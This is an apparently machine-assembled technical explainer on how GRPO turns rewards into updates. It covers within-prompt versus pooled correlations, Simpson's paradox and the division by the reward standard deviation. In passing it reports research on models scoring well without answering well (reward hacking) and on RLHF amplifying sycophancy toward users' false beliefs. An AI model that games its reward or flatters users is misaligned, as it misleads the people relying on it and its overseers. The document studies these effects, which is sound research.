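# When reward correlations within prompts and across all prompts disagree in alignment training

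## How group-relative training turns rewards into updates

Reinforcement learning follows the long first stage of language-model training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model writes responses to prompts, a grader gives each response a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve mathematics and programming, and also in alignment training, which aims to produce a model that is helpful and honest and declines to assist with harm.

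The procedure also changes properties of the responses that no grader scores. Responses may grow longer, agree with the user more often, or include more hedges such as "I may be wrong". *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) studies such side effects and traces them to how a property varies with reward. There is more than one way to measure this relationship, because a training run covers many prompts.

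### Policy and reward

A prompt $x$ is the text that the model receives, and a response $y$ is the text that it produces. The model gives every possible response a probability, and a program samples from those probabilities one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Viewed this way, the model is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two responses sampled for the same prompt usually differ, and group-relative training depends on these differences.

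A reward, $r(x,y)$, is the number the grader gives to a response. The grader may be an automatic checker, which compares a final answer with a reference answer or runs a program against tests, and typically returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. It may also be a reward model, a second neural network trained on earlier judgements to predict how good a response is.

One training run can combine rule-based rewards with learned reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reasoning model trained with rule-based rewards on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The developers avoided learned reward models for these problems because, in their experience, a policy in large-scale training finds ways to score well without answering well. No rule was available for general requests, so they trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses and another for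 safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Each general prompt belonged to one of the two datasets and got its reward from the matching model. Prompts in the same run can therefore differ in grader as well as difficulty, and a given score is not guaranteed to mean the same thing under different graders.

### The policy gradient

Training tries to raise the expected reward: the average over prompts of the average reward that the policy earns on each. The usual tool is the policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to move the parameters:

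$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and sampled responses. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains each factor in the product. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely, and the multiplier $A$ measures how good the response was. The update makes the response more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if $A$ is negative, and the size of $A$ determines how strong the update is.

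The simplest choice for $A$ is the reward itself. With rewards of 0 and 1, each correct sample then gets a push upwards and each wrong one gets no push at all. This is right on average but noisy, since the outcome depends heavily on which responses happened to come up. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$, a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the particular response. The baseline does not alter the expected direction, for a reason that takes one line:

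$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one whatever the parameters are, so pushing all of them up equally has no effect. Algorithms can therefore subtract a standard for that prompt from each response's reward. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better the response did than the standard. Algorithms differ largely in where the standard comes from.

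### One step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Yin and colleagues (2026) call it the "de facto standard" among reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models.

A step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of $G$ responses from the current policy, and the grader scores every one. The algorithm then works out the mean $\bar r$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ (the typical distance from the mean) of the rewards in that group alone, and gives response $i$ the group-relative advantage

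$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2$$

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. The policy-gradient formula then uses the advantages to compute a parameter change that makes responses with rewards above their group's mean more likely and those below it less likely. A single update to the shared parameters combines the contributions from all prompts in the batch.

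Group sizes vary. *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions per training step, while Soubki and colleagues, working with a much smaller model, sampled eight responses to each of 16 questions.

Two further parts of the algorithm keep the policy from moving too far at once. The first, clipping, matters when several updates reuse the same samples, because after the first update the policy is no longer the one that produced them. GRPO tracks the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and the token stops contributing once the ratio has moved far enough in the direction set by the advantage. Clipping has no effect at the first update on a fresh batch, since every ratio starts at 1. The second part is a penalty for distance from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that many training runs for reasoning now switch the penalty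 off. Neither part changes which responses count as good, because that depends on the advantage.

If a group of eight responses to one arithmetic problem includes three correct ones, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation of rewards of 0 and 1 is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of correct responses, so here it is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Each correct response therefore has an advantage of $0.625/0.484 \approx +1.29$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.375/0.484 \approx -0.77$.

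(These figures divide the sum of squares by $G$, the convention that *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, writes out in full. Code that divides by $G-1$ instead gives +1.21 and −0.72, which changes nothing of substance.)

The three positive advantages add up to 3.87 and the five negative ones to −3.87. Deviations from a mean always cancel, so the advantages in every group sum to zero, however well the policy did on the prompt. In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) therefore warn that the value of the function GRPO optimises is not a reliable sign of whether the policy is improving. Developers should not use it to monitor training, so they have to look at the rewards instead.

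If all eight responses had been correct, or all eight wrong, every deviation would have been zero and the prompt's rewards would have contributed nothing to the update. Dividing by $\sigma$ also affects how much each prompt counts, and some variants of GRPO leave it out, but dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of an advantage.

The cancellation argument requires the baseline to be independent of the response being judged, but the group mean is not quite independent because it includes that response's reward. Lambert shows that, for the version without the division, this only changes the advantages by a constant factor. Multiplying each advantage by $G/(G-1)$ gives exactly the reward minus the mean reward of the *other* responses. In the group of eight, a correct response beats the mean of all eight by 0.625 and the mean of the other seven by 0.714, which is 8/7 as large.

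### Why GRPO has no value model

Before GRPO, the common choice for language models was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a value model (also called a critic), a separate network that reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the reward still to come. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* to remove the value model, because it is usually about as large as the policy and so adds a lot of memory and computation. They also said it is hard to train well, since it has to make a prediction at every token while the grader usually scores only the finished response. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several responses to the same question as the baseline, and they sampled 64 responses per question. They added that this suits reward models, which are typically trained on comparisons between responses to the same question.

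The later *DeepSeek-R1* paper gave another argument against relying on a value model. In long chains of reasoning, the model often abandons its first approach halfway through, and a half-finished response is then a poor guide to the final reward. One PPO setting controls how far the method relies on the value model's intermediate predictions. In the paper's comparison on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the default value of this setting. PPO came close to GRPO when the developers changed the setting to remove that reliance and used the value model only as a baseline. This is fair evidence that the predictions were the weak point, though it comes from one model and one kind of task.

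Whether to drop the value model is less settled than it was in 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* led most open-source developers to drop it, and *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that the field had converged on baselines computed from several samples of one prompt, while a smaller group tried to repair the value model. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches over more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few responses, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. On short mathematics problems, GRPO matched or beat PPO once each update used between 256 and about 1,000 responses, depending on how heavily PPO relied on its value model. On long tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO needed about 2,000 responses per update to match PPO.

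Returning to value models would probably not remove the comparison within prompts. An accurate value model will predict a high reward on an easy prompt and a low one on a hard prompt, so PPO would also measure a response roughly against what the policy usually earns on that prompt. This is an inference from the formulas, and Wei and colleagues did not test it.

### Traits, covariance and correlation

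A trait is any measurable property of a prompt and response. Soubki and colleagues define it through a scoring function $s(x,y)$, which returns a number for each prompt and response together. For hedging, $s$ could be 1 if the response qualifies its answer and 0 if it does not, or it could count the qualifying phrases. The trait level of a model is then the expected score:

$$T = \sum_{x,y} P(x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(x,y)$$

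where $P(x)$ is the probability of drawing prompt $x$. With the 0-or-1 score, the level of hedging is simply the share of responses that hedge.

Because of the factor $P(x)$, the level depends on the set of prompts as well as the model. Suppose a model hedges in 60% of its responses to medical questions and 10% of its responses to arithmetic questions. Its level of hedging is 35% on an even mix of the two and 20% on a mix with four arithmetic questions for each medical one. Soubki and colleagues measure traits on a fixed set of prompts held out from training, so a change in the level must come from the policy.

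They also separate traits of the output from traits of the model's internal activity. Whether a written response hedges depends only on the text, so its score is the same before and after an update. The score for a trait that researchers read from the network's internal activations may change even when the text doesn't, because the updated network may process the text differently.

To say how a trait goes with reward one needs two notions from elementary statistics. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. Orloff and Bloom, in *Covariance and Correlation*, a course reading from MIT, give the height and weight of giraffes as an example: when one is large the other tends to be large as well, so the covariance is positive. For reward and a trait it is

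$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,s) = \mathbb{E}\left[(r-\mu_r)(s-\mu_s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[rs\right] - \mu_r\mu_s$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ are the two means. The size of a covariance depends on the units, which makes covariances hard to compare. Correlation removes the units by dividing by both standard deviations, as the 2014 version of the same MIT reading explains, and always lies between −1 and 1. Since standard deviations are positive, covariance and correlation agree in sign wherever both exist. If one of the quantities does not vary at all, the covariance is zero and the correlation is undefined.

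If two of the three correct responses in the group of eight hedge, and one of the five wrong ones does, the mean reward and the mean of the trait are both 0.375. A quarter of the responses are both correct and hedged, so the covariance is $0.25 - 0.375^2 \approx 0.11$ and the correlation is about 0.47. If all three hedged responses had been wrong, the covariance would have been about −0.14 and the correlation −0.60.

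The grader in this example checks only the answer, and nothing suggests that hedging helped the model get the arithmetic right. In the first case, the update on this prompt still favours hedging on balance, because the three hedged responses have advantages of +1.29, +1.29 and −0.77, a total of +1.81, while the five plain ones total −1.81. With only eight samples, another draw from the same policy might show a weaker relation between hedging and reward, or the opposite one.

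A real batch contains many prompts, and we can compute the correlation between hedging and reward within each prompt's responses or across all responses in the batch. The two can have opposite signs (Simpson's paradox), in which case it matters which one the update follows.

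## Why a correlation can reverse when prompts are pooled

Hedged answers can receive higher rewards than plain answers to the same prompt and still receive lower rewards on average across a whole batch. This happens when the model hedges mostly on prompts where every answer receives a low reward. The pooled correlation combines differences between responses to the same prompt with differences between prompts, and a standard identity separates the two exactly.

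### The law of total covariance

For reward $r$, trait $s$ and prompt $x$, the law of total covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,s) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Cov}(r,s \mid x)\right] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\left(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[s \mid x]\right)$$

The left side is the pooled covariance, over all prompts and responses. "$\mid x$" means "among responses to prompt $x$", so $\mathbb{E}[r \mid x]$ is a prompt's mean reward and $\mathbb{E}[s \mid x]$ is its mean trait level.

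The proof needs only the definition of covariance as the mean of the product minus the product of the means. Applied to a single prompt and rearranged, the definition gives

$$\mathbb{E}[rs \mid x] = \mathrm{Cov}(r,s \mid x) + \mathbb{E}[r \mid x]\,\mathbb{E}[s \mid x]$$

Averaging both sides over prompts gives $\mathbb{E}[rs]$ on the left. Subtracting the product of the overall means, $\mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[s]$, from both sides turns the left side into the pooled covariance. The right side becomes the average of $\mathrm{Cov}(r,s \mid x)$ plus the covariance of the prompts' means, because each overall mean is the average of the prompts' means.

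The term $\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{Cov}(r,s \mid x)]$ is the within-prompt covariance, which is the covariance among each prompt's responses, averaged over prompts. Because each response is compared with the means for its own prompt, a prompt's difficulty has no effect if it shifts the rewards of all its responses by the same amount. For a trait that is either present or absent, such as hedging, a prompt's covariance is $h(1-h)$ times the reward gap, where $h$ is the share of responses with the trait and the gap is their mean reward minus that of the others. A prompt on which the model always or never hedges therefore contributes nothing. Because the term is an average, it can be positive even if the relation is negative on some prompts.

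The other term is the between-prompt covariance, which depends only on each prompt's mean reward and mean trait level. It is positive if prompts with higher mean rewards also tend to have higher levels of the trait.

Covariances add up in this way, but correlations do not, because each correlation has its own pair of standard deviations in the denominator. The pooled correlation still has the same sign as the pooled covariance, so a reversal requires the between-prompt part to be opposite in sign to the within-prompt part and larger in magnitude.

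### Hedging on easy and hard prompts

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, and the policy hedges more often on the hard ones.

| Prompts | Share of responses hedged | Mean reward if hedged | Mean reward if not hedged | Mean reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| Hard | 80% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.28 |

Hedging goes with a gain of 0.1 on every prompt. Now take 1,000 responses, 500 from each kind of prompt, and ignore which prompt each came from. Of the 500 hedged responses, 100 answer easy prompts and 400 answer hard ones, so their mean reward is

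$$\frac{100 \times 0.9 + 400 \times 0.3}{500} = 0.42$$

The 500 unhedged responses consist of 400 to easy prompts and 100 to hard ones, with a mean reward of

$$\frac{400 \times 0.8 + 100 \times 0.2}{500} = 0.68$$

In the pooled data, hedged responses earn 0.26 less.

The law of total covariance accounts for the whole difference by splitting the pooled covariance into a within-prompt part and a between-prompt part. The covariance is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.016$ on easy prompts and $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.016$ on hard prompts, so the within-prompt part is +0.016. The overall mean reward is 0.55 and the overall share of hedging is 0.5. Easy prompts are 0.27 above that mean reward and 0.3 below that share of hedging, while hard prompts are 0.27 below and 0.3 above. The between-prompt part is therefore $-0.27 \times 0.3 = -0.081$, and the sum is −0.065. Direct calculation gives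 the same result, since half of all responses hedge and their mean reward is 0.26 lower than that of the other half, so the covariance is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (-0.26) = -0.065$.

If each response earns a reward of 1 or 0, so that the average reward is a pass rate, the correlation between hedging and reward is about +0.10 on an easy prompt and +0.09 on a hard one, but −0.26 in the pooled data. The correlation between average hedging and average reward across the two kinds of prompt is −1, because two points always lie on a straight line.

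Whether the sign flips depends on how much harder the hard prompts are. Let $D$ be the amount by which a hard prompt lowers the reward of any response, hedged or not. Hard prompts account for 80% of hedged responses and 20% of unhedged ones, a difference of 60 percentage points, so the pooled gap is $0.1 - 0.6D$. The gap turns negative once $D$ exceeds about 0.17, and in the example $D$ is 0.6, well above that threshold. If the policy hedged equally often on both kinds of prompt, the pooled gap would stay at 0.1 however large $D$ became.

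When each prompt has only a few sampled responses, chance moves a group's mean reward and mean trait level together, so some of the within-prompt covariance appears as covariance between groups. For groups of $G$ independent samples, the expected share is $1/G$. With eight responses per prompt, the two parts in the example would average about +0.014 and −0.079, and the total would still be about −0.065 in a large batch.

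### Literacy, medicine and university admissions

The sociologist Robinson described such a reversal in 1950 in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which distinguished correlations between properties of individual people from "ecological" correlations between the averages or percentages of groups. Among individual Americans, being native-born had a correlation of +0.118 with being able to read, but between the percentages for states, the correlation was −0.526. Someone who inferred the individual correlation from the state figures would have got its direction wrong, a mistake now called the ecological fallacy.

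Robinson's states correspond to prompts, and he compared the pooled correlation with the correlation between states. If each state is weighted by its population, the law of total covariance implies that the average covariance within states was positive and larger than the pooled covariance.

Simpson's paradox is named after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, but *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) traces a longer history. Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903 had already described associations that disappear when groups are combined. In Simpson's example, likewise, a treatment is associated with survival among men and among women, but not in the combined table. Cohen and Nagel had noted a change of sign in 1934, and Blyth introduced the word "paradox" in 1972.

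The most familiar real case concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for the autumn of 1973. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female ones. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the figures by department in *Science* in 1975. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the data for the six largest departments:

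| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Departments A and B admitted well over half of their applicants. About 51% of the men applied to one of these two, but only 7% of the women did. Most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

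The University of Pennsylvania page removes the effect of where people applied by weighting each department by its share of all applicants when recalculating both admission rates. The adjusted rates are 39% for men and 43% for women. The covariance between being a woman and being admitted is likewise positive within departments, at about +0.003 using the table's rounded percentages. By the law of total covariance, adding the covariance between departments, about −0.037, gives a total of about −0.034.

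Berkeley is a less clean example than its reputation suggests, because women had the lower admission rate in departments C and E. The four-point advantage for women after reweighting also comes almost entirely from department A, where only 108 women applied. Without that department, both reweighted rates are about 33%. We can safely conclude that differences within departments do not explain the large pooled gap, but the evidence that departments favoured women is much weaker.

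### Which figure answers which question

Simpson saw that neither the separate tables nor the combined table is always the right one to use. In his medical example he preferred the separate tables for men and women, since a treatment that helps both can hardly be worthless. But he also constructed an example with playing cards in which the combined table gave the sensible answer. In 1981 Lindley and Novick attached two stories to the same numbers, so no statistical test on the numbers could distinguish them. The separate tables were right when the third variable was a patient's sex, and the combined table was right when it was a plant's height, which the treatment itself affected.

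Pearl argues that causal structure determines whether to use the separate tables or the combined one. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, paths that run forwards from a treatment to an outcome carry the treatment's effect. Paths that begin with an arrow *into* the treatment can create an association even if the treatment does nothing. Pearl's back-door criterion allows us to split the data by a third variable if the treatment does not affect that variable and splitting by it blocks all of these misleading paths. If doctors give a drug more often to women, and women recover more often anyway, sex meets the criterion, so the separate tables for men and women are right. If the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, splitting patients by their blood pressure after treatment would hide part of the benefit, so the combined table is right.

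Pearl does not discuss language models, but the criterion also applies to the hedging example. The prompt affects both how often the policy hedges and how much reward it earns, while a hedge cannot change the prompt. The effect of hedging on reward should therefore be estimated by comparing responses to the same prompt. If nothing else distinguishes the hedged responses, hedging every response would give a mean reward of $(0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6$, and hedging none would give $(0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5$. The effect is +0.1, and the pooled gap of −0.26 is misleading. Splitting by response length, by contrast, could be a mistake, because a hedge adds words and length may itself affect the reward.

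The pooled figure is still correct for this set of prompts. An auditor who draws a response at random and sees that it hedges, but does not know the prompt, should expect a reward of 0.42. Knowing the effect of hedging would not improve that prediction.

Pearl also explains that the reversal looks impossible at first because people tend to read an association as an effect, and their intuition is correct for effects. According to his theorem, if an action makes an event more probable in every subpopulation and does not change the subpopulations' relative sizes, it also makes the event more probable in the whole population. The condition on relative sizes also matters for safety figures, because a change in the mix of prompts can produce a reversal between two evaluations. The later section on audits discusses this problem.

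Comparing responses to the same prompt is not always enough to find an effect, because those responses can differ in other ways. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, for example, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models trivial counting questions, such as how many fruits an apple and an orange make, with irrelevant statements inserted. In one version, they sampled five responses to each question, ranked them by reasoning length, and computed the accuracy at each rank. Every rank covered the same questions, so differences in question difficulty could not affect the result. With five irrelevant mathematical statements in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as the reasoning got longer.

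In another version, Gema and colleagues told the models how much to reason, and DeepSeek R1 did not show this steep drop. The instructions changed the actual length only modestly, so the comparison is not decisive. But it fits a simple explanation, that pursuing an irrelevant statement both lengthens the reasoning and leads to the wrong count. Length would then correlate with failure within each prompt without causing it.

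### Related effects with other causes

Researchers have found several effects in preference training that resemble this reversal but have different causes. Splitting the data by prompt does not address them.

One reason is confounding in preference data, the comparisons used to train reward models. A person sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Often the same person wrote the prompt, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the person's aims then influence both the prompt and the choice. Medical experts, for example, may ask about niche topics and also prefer answers full of technical terms. We then can't tell from the data whether such answers suit the topic or only the experts.

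Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the problem on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with one set of prompts for judging helpfulness and another for judging harmlessness. A modified version adds synthetic judgements, so each set of prompts also has labels for the other aim. This let them vary how often the aim matched the type of prompt, from half of the training examples to all of them. Their reward models received the aim as an input. When aim and prompt type always matched in training, the models did well on new examples of the same kind. On examples where they did not match, accuracy fell to just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

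Accuracy on the mismatched examples improved as more of them appeared in the training data. Giving each aim its own output also improved accuracy, and adding a training penalty that discourages the model from encoding prompt type improved it further. But all the designs failed when aim and prompt type matched perfectly, so these changes to the model could not make up for missing mismatched examples.

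In the hedging example, by contrast, the data are enough to find the relation on each prompt. When preferences are perfectly confounded, dividing the examples by prompt type does not help, because each type comes with only one aim. This confounding can be a problem even if no correlation changes sign.

Each comparison in preference data is between two responses to the same prompt, so the data determine only the difference in reward between them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that one can add any function of the prompt to the reward without changing how well it fits the data. They do not draw this conclusion, but it follows that preference data do not fix the between-prompt covariance of a learned reward. In the hedging example, adding 0.6 to every reward on the hard prompts leaves the within-prompt part of the covariance at +0.016 but moves the between-prompt part from −0.081 to +0.009,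 and so the pooled covariance from −0.065 to +0.025. This removes the reversal without changing any preference between two responses to the same prompt. A pooled correlation with a reward model's score therefore means less than one with the verdict of a checker that marks answers right or wrong.

A different kind of reversal occurs between single texts and large collections of texts. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) examines how a text's reward relates to its probability under the model before alignment. In a 7-billion-parameter model from the Llama 2 family, the rank correlation was 0.38 for single texts, but for the averages of large collections the correlation was −0.93. A toy experiment with 1,000 artificial strings gave 0.43 for single strings and −0.92 for the averages of collections.

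The negative relation follows from the form of the aligned model. In theory, alignment with a penalty for distance from the original model $p$ produces a model $q$ with

$$\log q(y) = \log p(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a large collection sampled from $q$, the average of $\log q(y)$ is almost certain to lie close to a fixed value. The averages of $\log p(y)$ and $r(y)/\beta$ must then add up to roughly a constant, so a collection with a higher average reward has a lower average probability under the original model. This holds whatever the relation between single texts may be.

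Tan and colleagues call the result an instance of Simpson's paradox, but their groups are collections of responses to the same 1,000 prompts, not individual prompts. The collections differed in sampling method and temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Robinson's study is a closer parallel because, like Tan and colleagues, it compared a correlation over individual items with one over group averages. A negative correlation between collections therefore gives no reason to expect less probable responses to a given prompt to receive higher rewards.

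Two measures of what a reward favours can disagree even on a single prompt, without any pooling. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and responses that either agree with the user or correct them. They prove that people can prefer the agreeing response in almost all comparisons even though the learned reward is lower on average for agreeing responses than for corrections.

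A correlation can reverse because of how reward models turn comparisons into scores. In the usual model, the probability that one response beats another is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference between their scores. A response that wins 75% of the time needs a lead of only 1.1, while one that wins less than 1% of the time must be about 5 behind. Suppose all corrections score 0, four fifths of the agreeing responses score 1.1, and the remaining fifth score −5, perhaps because they endorse something dangerous. Agreement then wins about 60% of the comparisons, but its mean score is $0.8 \times 1.1 - 0.2 \times 5 = -0.12$, because its losses are much larger than its wins. By the lemma, the same can happen at any win rate below 100% if the rare losses are large enough.

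The covariance between agreement and reward has the same sign as the difference in mean score, so it is negative in this example. Someone who looked only at how often agreement wins would get the sign of the within-prompt relation wrong, and no regrouping of prompts would correct the error.

To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each of a large set of prompts and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The two kinds of response came from different instructions, so differences in style may explain part of the gap. Even so, the sign of the gap predicted how sycophancy changed when they sampled several new responses from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples increased, sycophancy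 rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher mean reward and fell on the others.

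## What the group-relative advantage keeps, removes and reweights

In the hedging example, the covariance between hedging and reward was +0.016 within prompts and −0.065 in the pooled data. Group-relative training follows the within-prompt covariance. It would do so even without subtracting the group mean, which greatly reduces noise but leaves the average update unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation does change what the model learns.

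### Subtracting the group mean

GRPO subtracts each prompt's mean reward from the rewards of its responses. Any reward is its prompt's mean $\mu(x)$ plus a deviation $d(x,y)$, so the subtraction removes differences in average reward between prompts and leaves $d(x,y)$. Statisticians call this group-mean centring. When they study pupils in many schools, they often subtract each school's mean from its pupils' scores before fitting a regression, so that the slope compares pupils only with others at the same school.

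Centring the reward is enough, and the trait can stay as it is. The deviations average zero on every prompt, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[d(x,y)\,s(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Cov}(r,s \mid x)\right]$$

which is the within-prompt covariance. Adding 0.6 to every reward on the hard prompts, which removed the reversal in the previous section, leaves every advantage where it was.

### Why the between-prompt part was only noise

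One might conclude that without centring the pooled correlation would steer the model, so that raw rewards would teach it to hedge less. This is wrong. The prompt's mean reward depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the expected gradient as any such baseline does:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mu(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]}_{=\,0} + \mathbb{E}\left[d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right]$$

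The first term vanishes on each prompt separately, so it makes no difference that all prompts share the same parameters.

The hedging example illustrates this. Suppose a single parameter shifts the log-odds of hedging equally on every prompt. The derivative of a response's log-probability is then $1-h$ if it hedges and $-h$ if it does not, where $h$ is the share of hedged responses on that prompt. With raw rewards, the expected update is $0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.016$ on easy prompts and $0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.016$ on hard ones. Hedging therefore increases on both, and the update equals the within-prompt covariance between hedging and reward.

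A batch baseline, which subtracts the mean reward of all responses in the step, gives the same result on average. It leaves responses to easy prompts mostly above zero and responses to hard prompts mostly below, but these differences cancel in expectation too. What varies is the noise. If each kind of response always earns its mean reward, the figures for a single sampled response are:

| Baseline | Expected update | Standard deviation | Responses needed for the noise to shrink to 0.016 |
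|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.016 | 0.257 | 257 |
| Mean of all prompts (0.55) | 0.016 | 0.132 | 68 |
| Mean of the prompt (0.82 or 0.28) | 0.016 | 0.024 | 2 to 3 |

Between-prompt differences in reward can therefore push hedging the wrong way by chance in a single batch, but their effect averages out over many batches. The proof assumes that the current policy produced the responses. If training reuses old samples without fully correcting for changes in the policy, the cancellation is no longer exact, and between-prompt differences can affect the average update. This caveat and the application to pooled correlations are both inferences from the algebra.

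### Dividing by the standard deviation

Subtracting a baseline preserves the expected gradient, but dividing by a statistic of the sampled rewards does not, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. To see what it does to a trait, define selection on the trait as the average of advantage times trait over a prompt's responses. With centring alone, this is the prompt's covariance between reward and trait. After the division it becomes

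$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,s \mid x)}{\sigma_r(x)} = \rho(x)\,\sigma_s(x)$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the correlation between reward and trait among responses to that prompt, and $\sigma_r(x)$ and $\sigma_s(x)$ are their standard deviations. The size of the reward differences has dropped out. What matters is how consistently the trait goes with higher reward, and how much the trait varies.

If every hedged answer to a prompt earns exactly 0.1 more than every plain one, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.04, and dividing by it raises selection on hedging from 0.016 to 0.4. Selection would still be 0.4 if hedging earned only 0.001 more, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion. If rewards are instead 0 or 1 and hedging raises the pass rate by ten points, hedging correlates only weakly with reward, and selection after the division is about 0.042 on easy prompts and 0.036 on hard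 ones.

Dividing by the reward standard deviation cannot change the sign of selection on a single prompt, but it can change the sign of the average over prompts. If one prompt has a covariance of +0.02 and a reward standard deviation of 0.5, and another has −0.01 and 0.05, the average covariance is +0.005, so centring alone favours the trait. After division, the two prompts contribute +0.04 and −0.2, which average to −0.08, so the trait is selected against. This too is an inference from the formula. It implies that when prompts disagree, the sign of the average within-prompt covariance does not determine whether standard GRPO favours the trait.

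### The objective the division implies

When rewards are 0 or 1, the division has a neat interpretation. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms climb the average over prompts of some increasing function of the pass rate $p$, and differ only in the function. Raw rewards give $p$ itself. For GRPO, the expected contribution of a prompt is the gradient of its pass rate divided by the standard deviation of its rewards, and the chain rule turns this into

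$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

GRPO thus raises roughly the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, where $p$ is a prompt's pass rate. The weight on each pass rate is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is proportional to the slope of this curve and is largest near 0 and 1. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% therefore counts about four times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%.

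The result is exact only for very large groups. For groups of realistic size, Davis and Recht fix the number of *other* correct responses in the group, so that a response's advantage depends only on whether it is correct, and then average over that number. The last column below comes from their formula for groups of eight. The weights and silent shares are the same for $p$ and $1-p$.

| Pass rate | Groups with all rewards equal | Weight, very large groups | Weight, groups of eight |
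|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 43% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 66% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 92% | 10.1 | 2.6 |

In the limit of large groups, a prompt with a 1% pass rate has five times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate. In groups of eight, it has only 1.4 times the weight. The formula implies that a weight cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about 2.6 for eight responses and 7.9 for the 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used. Group size therefore affects the relative weights of prompts as well as the noise in training.

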